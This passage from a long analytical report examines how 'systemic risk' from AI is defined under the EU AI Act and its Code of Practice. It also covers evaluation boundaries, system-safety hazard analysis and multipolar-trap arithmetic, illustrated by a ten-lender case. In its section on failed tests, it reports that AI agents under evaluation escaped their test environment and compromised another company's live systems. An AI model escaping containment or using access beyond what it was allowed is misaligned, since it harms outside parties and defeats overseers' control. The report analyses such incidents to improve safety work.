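Article 52 supports the view that capability alone does not settle whether a model presents systemic risks. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a provider whose model meets the criteria can still try to show that the model's particular characteristics keep it from presenting such risks. In practice, the provider has to persuade the Commission, so a highly capable model will normally be classified as systemic unless the provider succeeds. An analyst should therefore not cite the classification as evidence that anyone has found a particular danger in the model.

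### What the Code of Practice requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns the definition into a procedure. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that follows the Code benefits from a presumption that it complies with the parts of the Act that the Code covers. According to Hacker and colleagues, it specifies four systemic risks, which signatories must assess:

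- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- offensive use of AI in cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but each provider largely decides which risks it identifies. The Code mentions discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage as matters to consider, but none of them is among the four specified risks. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will give these matters much attention, and companies have an obvious reason not to add to their own duties.

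The list came out of a dispute during drafting. Some participants wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted to give equal attention to harms to rights, which may be more likely and are already affecting people. The four specified risks mostly reflect the concern with extreme dangers.

### Enforcement in late 2026

According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and only the Commission can enforce them. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

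The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the 10^25 presumption. It postponed the separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now, companies that want to know what "systemic risk" covers must rely mostly on the Commission's guidance and the Code.

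### Three cases

The definitions lead to quite different answers for a model that helps a novice make a pathogen, for the ten lenders that rely on one model, and for news publishers that slowly lose income. In the last case, suppose that chatbots and search engines answer readers' questions from news articles, so fewer people visit the publishers' sites and the publishers earn less from advertising and subscriptions. Readers save time, and no company intends to ruin the press.

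The lending case needs two rows because a failure of the shared model would stop all ten lenders, and the roofer loses his second opinion even when the model works.

| Case | Finance | DSA, Article 34 | AI Act, Article 3(65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps a novice make a pathogen | No, although a large outbreak could disrupt finance | Usually no, unless a very large platform or search engine offers the model | Yes, if it is an advanced general-purpose model |
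| The shared model stops ten lenders at once | Yes, if the lenders matter enough to the economy | No | Probably not |
| All ten lenders refuse the same people | No, because the financial system keeps working | No | Probably not |
| News publishers slowly lose income | No | Possibly, if a very large search engine or platform provides the answers | Doubtful |

The pathogen case is clearly misuse, and the *International AI Safety Report* would place it under malicious use. It is also a systemic risk under the AI Act. Recital 110 mentions models that make weapons easier to develop, and the Code requires signatories to assess biological risks. The risk need not be structural, since a single provider might greatly reduce it with better safeguards.

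Even this case can fall outside the Act if the model is too specialised. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a model that designs proteins. They judged that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though they call this assessment subjective, and other researchers doubt that such tools add much to the danger. They put ESM3's training at about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission could still designate a model of that size, but only if it were general-purpose. Its guidelines treat the ability to generate language as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

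In the lending case, the vendor's model only reviews loans, so it is probably not a general-purpose model. If the vendor had built it on a leading general-purpose model, the developer of that model would have duties under Article 55. But ten lenders that shared an older, weaker model would be just as dependent on it, so the risk is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities. A simultaneous stop to lending fits the chain reaction described in Recital 110 fairly well, but a recital can't create a duty that the articles leave out.

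The lenders would not have to assess the risk as providers either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The rules for high-risk systems will later cover the lending model, but they mainly concern how each system works. A lender could follow them fully without asking whether its nine competitors use the same model.

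The financial definition fits the possible stop to lending better, because dependence on one supplier is a shared exposure. Its weakness here is scale, since ten lenders in one region may matter little to a national economy even if they matter a great deal to their borrowers. It also doesn't cover the roofer's refusals, because a financial system can be stable when he is turned away ten times.

The publishers' loss clearly affects the EU market, and it can spread through every product that summarises news. But fairly modest models can summarise articles too, so the risk may not be specific to the most advanced ones. The DSA is a better fit, because the fundamental rights in Article 34 include the freedom and pluralism of the media. A very large search engine that places AI answers above its links might have to assess the effect on publishers. A separate chatbot that caused the same loss of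 readers would have no such duty under the DSA unless the Commission designated it as a very large service.

### A wider academic taxonomy

Researchers often use the term more broadly than the Code does. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, adopted the AI Act's definition but took it to mean large-scale risks to society. They searched three academic databases for work on AI that used phrases such as "systemic risk", "structural harm", "existential risk" or "societal impact". Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents and kept 86. A rapid review of these produced 50 sources of risk, such as unclear responsibility and gaps in knowledge, and 13 categories of risk:

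- control, security and warfare
- democracy, governance and power
- discrimination and fundamental rights
- economy and information
- environment and harms to non-humans
- irreversible change

In this taxonomy, the pathogen belongs under warfare, the lenders under economy or discrimination, and the publishers under economy or information. But the taxonomy can't show that any of these risks is likely or serious, because Uuk and colleagues recorded what the literature describes without judging its plausibility. The categories also overlap, since a failure of governance may cause a discriminatory outcome that appears under another heading. The taxonomy is most useful as a checklist of harms that an analyst might have missed.

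### Criticism of the legal term and the case for flexibility

Carey argues that the AI Act has made uncertainty a permanent part of the law. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the best existing models, so the standard changes whenever a better model appears. It also leaves providers to work out much of what systemic risk means, and Carey expects them to favour risks they can measure with technical tests. Its systemic-risk duties apply to models, although the harm often depends on the products and institutions that use them. Khutsishvili (2025) similarly objects in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* that a law treating systemic risk as a technical property of a model will lead to technical remedies and neglect the conditions in which people use the model.

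The Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who finds the definition of "systemic risk" ambiguous because it relies on unclear and overlapping phrases such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". He asks whether providers will exploit this, for instance by conceding that a risk is significant while denying that it is systemic. Given providers' incentives, the worry is reasonable, but it is not evidence that any provider has done so.

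The Commission's original proposal for the Act centred on the category "high risk", and Keller and colleagues criticised it for not covering risks to financial stability. The final Act added "systemic risk", but with a different meaning, and the definition in Article 3(65) does not mention the financial system. A financial crisis could still count as harm to the EU market or to society, but only if the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk from ten banks using the same mediocre model would probably not meet that condition.

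The argument for a flexible term is that the technology was hard to predict. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and lawmakers had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A closed list of risks from 2021 would have become outdated. Under Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, the compute threshold should change with the technology, and Article 51 lets the Commission change it without a new law.

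Carey's own example of law based on uncertain science partly supports this approach, because a regulator that expects its evidence to change needs rules it can revise. The EU once set rules on the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Experts later questioned catching the larger fish, because this removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring.

Flexibility is easier to defend for the threshold than for the definition of the risk. A company can count its training operations and know whether the law presumes that its model is covered, even if the Commission later changes the threshold. The company will find it much harder to know which harms it must look for beyond the Code's four, and it is the first to decide what they are.

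Hacker and colleagues propose separating these two questions. The Act would define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, then state openly that only some providers have duties, perhaps those above a certain size or compute threshold. Their criteria are the scale of the harm and whether it is collective, hard to reverse, and able to spread in unpredictable ways. They explicitly include failures that occur because many organisations rely on a single model. The lenders' dependence could then count as systemic if it were large enough, but the Act would still have to give someone the duty to assess it, and neither the vendor nor any one lender can see the whole market.

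## Choosing what to examine: the model, its users or the wider system

In the lending case, an auditor who tests one lender's model may find that it predicts defaults as well as the old reviewers did and refuses no more people. Both findings would be correct, but the auditor would miss that the roofer can't get a loan elsewhere, because that depends on the other nine lenders. The boundary of an analysis separates what the analyst examines from what the analyst takes as given, and even a careful analyst won't find a cause that lies outside it.

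### Boundaries that are too narrow

Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, a habit called abstraction. This makes software easy to reuse, but Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that it misleads researchers who try to build fair algorithms. In their view, fairness belongs to a whole court or workplace, including its people and rules, so nobody can establish it by examining the software alone.

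Their main example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. A judge sees the score and then decides whether to release the defendant, require bail or keep the defendant in jail. Suppose the developer guarantees that racial disparities in treatment will stay below a certain level if courts use the recommended thresholds. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the score. If a judge follows it for some defendants and overrules it for others, the real disparity may be larger, although the software works exactly as before. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap: the developer has left out part of the system that has to be fair. They describe four other traps:

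- **Portability:** a developer reuses a tool in a setting it doesn't suit. Even two courts in the same country may have different concerns about fairness.
- **Formalism:** a developer treats a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness. Journalists at ProPublica criticised the COMPAS risk score because its error rates differed between groups, and its maker replied that its accuracy was equal across groups. Mathematics can't settle which measure matters more.
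- **Ripple effect:** a developer overlooks how people change once they have the tool. Judges may defer to a score of dangerousness, and gradually care less about purposes of punishment that nobody has quantified, such as rehabilitation.
- **Solutionism:** a developer never asks whether the problem needs new technology at all.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies these traps to AI safety research and concludes that the field considers ripple effects only in a narrowly formal way.

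No analyst can include everything. Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, such as the score and the judge, and stating which parts an evaluation covers. An analyst who suspects a structural harm also has to include other actors who face the same incentives. A boundary around one lender's model and its staff meets the recommendation but leaves out the other nine lenders.

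### What to measure at each layer

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the setting than the last, and uses misinformation as an example.

| Layer | What evaluators measure | Misinformation | The lending case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model's outputs, training data and other technical parts | How often the model makes factual errors | How well the model predicts defaults |
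| Human interaction | What happens when particular people use the system for a particular purpose | Whether people believe the errors | Whether a lender's staff ever question a refusal |
| Systemic impact | Effects on society, institutions, the economy and the environment | Whether people lose trust in shared media | How many applicants all ten lenders refuse, and how many reviewers still work in the region |

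A high error rate is an early warning, but it doesn't show that anyone will be harmed. That depends on who reads the errors, whether the application labels its output as machine-made, and whether people have fact-checkers they trust. Weidinger and colleagues stress that the three layers have no sharp boundaries and that evaluators can work on all of them at once.

In practice, evaluators have mostly examined the model itself. Google DeepMind (2023) collected the safety evaluations then available for generative AI and found that 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. One likely reason is that capability is easier to test, since a developer can run the same test many times before release. A researcher who wants to know how a model affects trust in the media has to wait until many people use it, then separate its effect from everything else that changed.

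### The case against model-centred safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two traditions. Safety engineers usually assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. Researchers working on the most advanced AI models tend to examine properties that don't depend on a particular use, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

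Critics of model-centred work argue that examining a model alone can't show whether it is safe. Weidinger and colleagues credit Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, among others, with identifying a "sociotechnical gap", which arises when developers judge safety by technical components alone. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a stronger claim in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying the setting.

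Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email may only tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. A model could reliably avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write any emails, so spam scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better defences. Disinformation works similarly, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

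Narayanan and Kapoor also want outsiders to lead tests for misuse, because developers have an incentive not to test too thoroughly. A developer that built the strongest possible test might discover a danger it couldn't remove, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. The argument applies very well to structural harms, however. A better-informed model might detect a phisher's bad purpose, but the model in the lending case receives no bad request that it could refuse.

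### Accidents as failures of control

The engineer Nancy Leveson reached a similar view of safety by studying accidents in aircraft, spacecraft and medical machines. She pointed out that accidents also happen when every part works as specified, because the parts can interact dangerously. An investigator who looks only for a broken part can miss this kind of cause. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Operators have to keep a machine within safe limits, managers have to do the same for operators, and regulators for companies. An accident means that somewhere this control was missing, too weak or based on wrong information.

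*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach, known as system safety, to AI. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model predicts.) Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue that good scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment are necessary but not enough to show that a deployed system is safe. They cite a warning from Roel Dobbe, who also works on AI system safety, that developers often confuse safety with better performance and so push responsibility onto front-line engineers and customers.

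Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, has four steps. A small version for one lender in the lending case might go as follows:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome to prevent, here that people who would have repaid a loan can't get one. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, here that the lender relies on a faulty model and nobody corrects it.
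2. **Draw the control structure.** The analyst maps who can act on what, and what information comes back. One manager can suspend the model or switch it on again. Each month, the manager receives the default rate among approved borrowers.
3. **Ask how each action could be unsafe.** The manager might fail to suspend a faulty model, suspend it when no reviewers are left to take over, suspend it months too late, or end the suspension before the vendor has fixed the fault.
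4. **Ask why that could happen.** Suppose the fault makes the model refuse many good applicants. They leave no repayment records, so the default rate looks excellent and the manager sees no reason to act.

Every part of this system could meet its specification. The analysis points to better information as the remedy. For example, the lender could have a reviewer recheck a sample of refusals.

If the analyst then adds all ten lenders to the diagram, it shows another gap, a hazard without a controller. No one in the diagram can make sure that enough reviewers keep working in the region, because the vendor has no say over whom lenders employ and each lender controls only its own staff. This finding is more useful than a general complaint about the market because the analyst can take it to a financial supervisor or a trade association and ask whether either could act as the controller.

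The method gives no probabilities, and it covers only the losses that someone listed at the start. An analyst who listed only the lender's losses from bad loans would have missed the harm to refused applicants.

### Why the model still matters

Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) reasonably argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

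Some outputs are harmful in almost any setting. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They originally made the same exception for non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew it because a model can't determine whether someone consented. They added, however, that many developers reasonably block all nude images, which weakens their general claim. Developers can justify a blanket refusal without knowing the setting if it does little harm to ordinary users. Refusing to write any email would greatly inconvenience those users, but refusing to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious would affect very few people.

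Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that refusals could do much about biological weapons. They argued that the relevant information was already online, and that the hard part was the laboratory work, where most questions would look like ordinary biology. They were judging the models of early 2024, and their argument becomes less convincing if a newer model can guide a novice through the laboratory work.

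Timing is another reason to test the model. A developer can test a model before release but can't recall it once other people have downloaded copies. Systemic effects may become measurable only after the damage has begun, for example when ten lenders have already dismissed their reviewers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which Kapoor co-wrote, treats safety as at least as much a property of systems as of models. It still calls the safety of the underlying model crucial and advises developers to begin by choosing a suitable model.

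A wide boundary can leave nobody with a task, which is the most practical objection to it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that responsibility would be much clearer if safety were a property of models, since a company would be liable when its safety guarantee failed. Leveson's method partly answers the objection because it requires the analyst to identify who controls each hazard. The analyst can therefore widen the boundary one step at a time, recording which new cause each step adds and who could act on it. If nobody can, the analyst should either report the missing controller or go back to a narrower boundary where someone can act.

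Researchers who favour different boundaries seldom argue with one another. AI ethics has long studied injustice and present harms, while AI safety mostly tries to anticipate risks from new capabilities. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields. They found that 95.4% did not engage with the other field and only 59 seriously tried to connect the two. Kroll and colleagues reject the study of risks from hypothetical future AI, especially where it distracts from real systems. But hazard analysis is meant to find accidents before they happen, so it is odd to exclude a hazard mainly because it lies in the future.

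### Incidents at each layer

*Whose Risks Count?*, by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), provides some evidence of how recorded harms divide between the three layers and how much companies tell investors about them. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. For 1,901 of these, a company that supplied or used the AI system had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the incident. Such reports must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important.

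A language model assigned each incident one of Weidinger and colleagues' layers and one of 24 types of risk, based on the incident's record and the news articles cited there. A second model classified a 10% sample as a check. The two models' labels agreed fairly well on the layer, scoring 0.73 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was higher on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90), which suggests that the layer is harder to classify.

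| Layer | Share of safety evaluations in 2023 | Share of incidents | Incidents whose type of risk the company never disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 85.6% | 58% | 44% |
| Human interaction | 9.1% | 25% | 58% |
| Systemic impact | 5.3% | 17% | 60% |

Interaction and systemic impact made up about 42% of the incidents but only about 14% of the evaluations. The comparison is rough, since the evaluations concerned generative AI in 2023, while the incidents involve all kinds of AI since 2016. The incident shares also leave out seven cases in which a company had disclosed a type of risk and later dropped it.

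Disclosure differs much more by the kind of harm than by the layer. Allmendinger and colleagues grouped disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power as "social system harms". Companies had never disclosed the type of risk for 98% of the 169 incidents in this group, compared with 33% for system failures such as errors and security holes. In one 2024 case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and no risk in the filings of its parent company, Alphabet, matched the harm. The undisclosed share of all incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it has been 96% since 2024.

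Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it, which is rarely possible when the harm falls on the public at large. They couldn't test this directly because they had no data on what incidents cost. Their measure of disclosure is lenient, since it counts even a general sentence about the right type of risk.

Only 103 of the 169 harms to social systems were at the systemic layer. The layer records where a harm arises, and a fault in a model's capabilities can also harm society. An analyst looking for harms to society in an incident database should therefore search by who suffered as well as by layer.

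The 17% figure also does not measure how much of the harm from AI is systemic. The databases rely on news coverage, and journalists report events, so the databases would not include a roofer who had been unable to get a second opinion. The need to match incidents to company filings also changed the mix of cases. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of those that Allmendinger and colleagues could match.

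### How organisations get used to warnings

An analysis that works outwards from the model to its users and society can easily miss causes inside the company that built the model. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found an organisational cause of this kind in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers who wanted to wait for warmer weather had to prove that the flight was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Vaughan called this gradual change the normalisation of deviance. The managers sincerely believed that the shuttle would be fine, so this kind of change can lead to disaster without anyone intending harm.

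Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They trace four mechanisms through Challenger, the Three Mile Island accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft:

- Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle. AI companies compete to release models first.
- Past success looks like proof of safety. A model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next one.
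- Information doesn't reach the people who decide. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them. In an AI company, testers may document a problem without having any authority to delay the release.
- Outside oversight weakens. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for which the US aviation regulator was responsible, and AI companies largely set and run their own tests.

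Kroll and colleagues found related failures in past disasters. In their account, Boeing told regulators that a new control system on the 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker, although the system differed in important ways on the new aircraft. This is an example of the portability trap. They also describe a model that was used to choose patients for extra medical care and measured illness by past spending. Although its developers had worried about bias, the model underestimated how ill Black patients were, because Black patients in the United States receive less care for the same conditions.

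These histories support fairly specific remedies. Barkett and colleagues want safety teams that don't report to the managers under pressure to release a model, written answers to safety objections, and new evidence of safety for each generation of models. Kroll and colleagues would also reward staff who keep asking awkward questions.

The histories are less useful for forecasting. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous failures because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry it covered, from healthcare to railways. If drift is that common, many organisations must drift for years without a catastrophe. An analyst who finds these mechanisms in an AI company has identified a hazard but still needs other evidence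 to estimate how likely a loss is.

### Three boundaries around a failed test

Tests can themselves cause incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and compromised live systems at another company, Hugging Face. Barkett and colleagues cite the case as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. Meta and Google also disclosed test incidents in 2026, both involving Irregular, a contractor that tests the security of AI models.

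If an analysis covers only the model, it attributes such an incident to what the model did and was able to do, and the remedy is to train the model differently. But evaluators often test a model because they suspect it can do dangerous things. If the analysis also covers the test set-up, the cause may be that the environment let the model reach something it should not have. Better isolation would then make tests of later models safer too.

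An analyst who also examines the contractor may find that the two companies' incidents have a common cause. If Irregular used the same arrangements for several customers, one weakness could affect them all, and a customer that investigated only its own test might mistake the weakness for a one-off error. But sharing a contractor doesn't prove that the incidents had the same cause. The analyst would have to show that the same practice contributed to both, and check whether tests by other contractors go wrong as often.

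A shared cause is not always structural. If Irregular could remove the weakness by changing its own procedures, the cause would lie with one company under the one-agent test, much as the identical refusals in the lending case depend partly on the vendor. The cause would be structural if AI companies wanted their tests done quickly and cheaply and every contractor had to compete on those terms, because a developer that replaced Irregular would then run much the same risk with the next contractor.

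## Testing whether competitors are caught in a multipolar trap

In a multipolar trap, each competitor gains by taking an action that leaves all of them worse off when all take it. Managers often defend a risky decision by saying that if they hold back, a competitor will go ahead. Sometimes this is true, but a company that simply wants to go ahead can give the same excuse, so an analyst has to check it. The result affects the choice of remedy, because a remedy that works for one kind of competition may do nothing for another.

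### From Hardin's pasture to Moloch

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known example in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Herdsmen graze cattle on a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with the others, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes or quotas.

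The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied related reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He contrasted futures where a single power controls the most advanced AI with "multipolar" futures where many powers compete. He argued that in a multipolar future, cheap machine labour could push wages below what people need to live on, and competition could favour whatever is most efficient, even if nobody valued the result.

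*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) made multipolar traps a common topic in discussions of AI. The essay describes competitors who can get more of what they compete for by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice displace those who don't. In the end everyone left has made it, so nobody is ahead and all of them have lost what they gave up.

Alexander took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, who blamed the misery of modern cities on an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Alexander wrote that nobody literally believes in such a demon, but that picturing the system as an agent makes it easier to see how far it is from being one.

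Critics complain that the Moloch metaphor makes policy choices look like fate. If a company cuts its safety budget and blames Moloch, people may forget that its board made the decision and that a legislature could have forbidden it. A different objection appears in the dialogue *Meditations on Mot*, where one speaker argues that trust and competent government are very hard to build, so "we could just agree" is an appeal to magic. The other concedes that Moloch is "no more useful a concept than Mot", the Canaanite god of death.

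Alexander thinks people can escape through coordination, so the complaint of fatalism doesn't apply to him, but it is fair about how others use the word. An analyst can avoid the problem by naming the competitors, estimating each one's gains and losses, and asking who could change them.

### The arithmetic of a trap

Let *n* be the number of actors. Each gains *b* by taking the action, and each actor that takes it imposes a cost *c* on every actor, itself included. Taking the action therefore changes an actor's own result by *b* − *c*, whatever the others do. If all of them take it, each ends up with *b* − *nc*. There is a trap when the first amount is positive and the second is negative, which means that

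*c* < *b* < *nc*

In the lending case, *n* is 10, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, so the condition holds. The table shows one lender's result relative to what it would be if all ten lenders in the region kept their reviewers.

| Other lenders that have switched | If this lender keeps its reviewers | If this lender switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

Switching always gains a lender 2 units, yet when all ten switch, each ends up 7 units worse off than at the start. The lenders may not notice the problem at first. The first lender to switch is 2 units ahead, and after a second switches, both are 1 unit ahead. After a third, all three break even, and from the fourth onwards the lenders that have switched are also worse off than at the start. By then, a lender that went back to using only reviewers would lose another 2 units.

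With only two lenders, each would end at plus 1 after both switched, so there would be no trap among lenders. In general, a trap needs more than *b*/*c* actors, here more than three. A merger can therefore end a trap by reducing the number of actors. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a rebuttal of Alexander's essay, gives the example of PayPal and its rival X.com, which merged in 2000 after PayPal's staff had been working 100-hour weeks to defeat X.com.

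The formula includes only the competitors. In a region with two lenders, both would be better off after switching but would still refuse the roofer. So a harm can be serious and structural even when the actors who cause it aren't in a trap. Competitors can also escape a trap in ways that harm other people. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* praises makers of cathode ray tubes, the bulky screens in old televisions, for forming a cartel to shrink production in an orderly way as demand fell. The European Commission fined tube makers in 2012 for fixing prices.

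An analyst will rarely know *b* and *c* exactly, but a range may be enough. In the lending case, the condition would still hold for ten lenders if *b* were anywhere between 2 and 5 and *c* between 0.8 and 1.2. The formula also assumes that the actors are alike and that *b* stays the same however many of them act. In practice, lenders that all save money may compete by cutting interest rates, so the tenth lender to switch would gain less than the first did. Formal models of races can let these amounts vary.

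### When assurance is enough

The lending case is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma. In the original, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both stayed silent than if they both confessed.

The stag hunt looks similar but has a different solution. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if he expects the other to help, and a hare if he doesn't. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both equilibria, so the result depends on what each hunter expects the other to do.

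A small change turns the lending case into a stag hunt. Suppose the lenders run a training scheme worth 4 units a year to each lender that keeps its reviewers, but the scheme closes if even one lender switches. If a lender expects the other nine to keep their reviewers, it expects 4 units from keeping its own and 2 from switching, so it keeps them. If it expects one of the others to switch, it expects minus 1 from keeping its reviewers and plus 1 from switching, so it switches too.

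In this version, publishing staffing figures might solve the problem, because a lender that can see the others keeping their reviewers has no reason to switch. In the original version, the figures wouldn't help, because a lender that was certain the other nine would keep their reviewers would still gain 2 units by switching. The analyst should therefore ask what each actor would do if it were sure the others would hold back. Past behaviour is better evidence of this than the actor's own answer, since everyone has a reason to sound cooperative.

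Even Alexander's essay groups the two problems together. It introduces multipolar traps with an example based on a passing remark of Bostrom's, a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day. Citizens must unite to kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. But nobody gains from the shocks, so everyone would stop if they could be sure that the others would stop enforcing the rules. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* imagines a family admitting over dinner that the system is nonsense and then telling their friends, until nobody enforces it. This could work because each conversation makes refusal safer. It would not work for the ten lenders, who could all agree that the region needs reviewers and still dismiss their own.

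In some problems where success depends on how many people cooperate, assuring each person that others will cooperate is not enough. In Alexander's *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of an older text, Wanda's Widgets earns an extra $10 million a year from an act that offends all its million customers. Each customer spends $100 a year there and would have to pay $150 elsewhere. About 100,000 of them would have to leave before the act became unprofitable. A customer who expects too few others to leave would waste $50 by joining the boycott. But a customer who expects more than enough others to leave can save $50 by staying, because the boycott will succeed anyway. Telling customers that the boycott is popular could therefore weaken it.

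### Changing the payoffs

In a true trap, someone has to change what an actor gains or loses by going ahead. In the lending case, a charge of more than 2 units a year on each lender that switched would be enough. If inspectors caught only half of them, the charge would have to be more than 4 units a year.

Alexander makes the same point in the FAQ with his main example, a thousand fish farms on one lake. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that stops it costs $300 a month. Each farm earns $700 a month if all of them use filters and nothing if none do. The farmers sign a pact to use filters, but one of them, Mike, refuses and earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others gradually stop using their filters too. Alexander's solution is for one farmer to declare himself King of the Lake and use force against anyone without a filter.

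In a passage reproduced in *Notes From Moloch*, Alexander describes a trade-off between "discoordination and tyranny", in which a central authority such as a king can end every trap but could also turn out to be a tyrant like Stalin.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that there are other ways out. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she collected examples of people managing shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems themselves, sometimes for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade farmers from sending more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him an incentive to enforce it.

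Ostrom's evidence refutes the claim that a commons must end in ruin, and Hardin later admitted that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons. Her evidence is still consistent with his arithmetic, because Törbel's fines changed what a farmer gained from an extra cow. The successful groups she studied tended to have clear membership, members who could watch one another and penalties that rose with repeated offences. In the failures she described, such conditions were weak or missing. An analyst can check whether a group of competitors meets these conditions before concluding that only a government can help.

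Repeated dealings can deter switching, as a fine would. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that true one-off prisoner's dilemmas are rare, and that people who deal with each other repeatedly usually learn to cooperate. Suppose each lender will keep its reviewers as long as the other nine do, but will switch permanently if any of them switches. A lender that switches first then gains 2 units in the first year and loses 7 in every later year, so switching is worthwhile only if it cares very little about the future. This deterrent works only if the others notice the switch and have later years in which to respond. A company that expects to win a race permanently therefore has much less to fear from retaliation.

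Some lenders could benefit from an agreement to keep their reviewers without waiting for the rest to join. If four kept their reviewers while the other six switched, the four would each end at minus 6, slightly better than the minus 7 they would get if all ten switched. The other six would do better still, at minus 3 each. The four would need to penalise any member that left, because each could gain 2 units by leaving.

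### How strong the competition has to be

Alexander's argument that competition drives out other values works best under perfect competition, where many firms sell identical products, anyone can enter the market and buyers know everything about it. Prices then fall until firms have no spare profit to spend on anything that doesn't help them compete.

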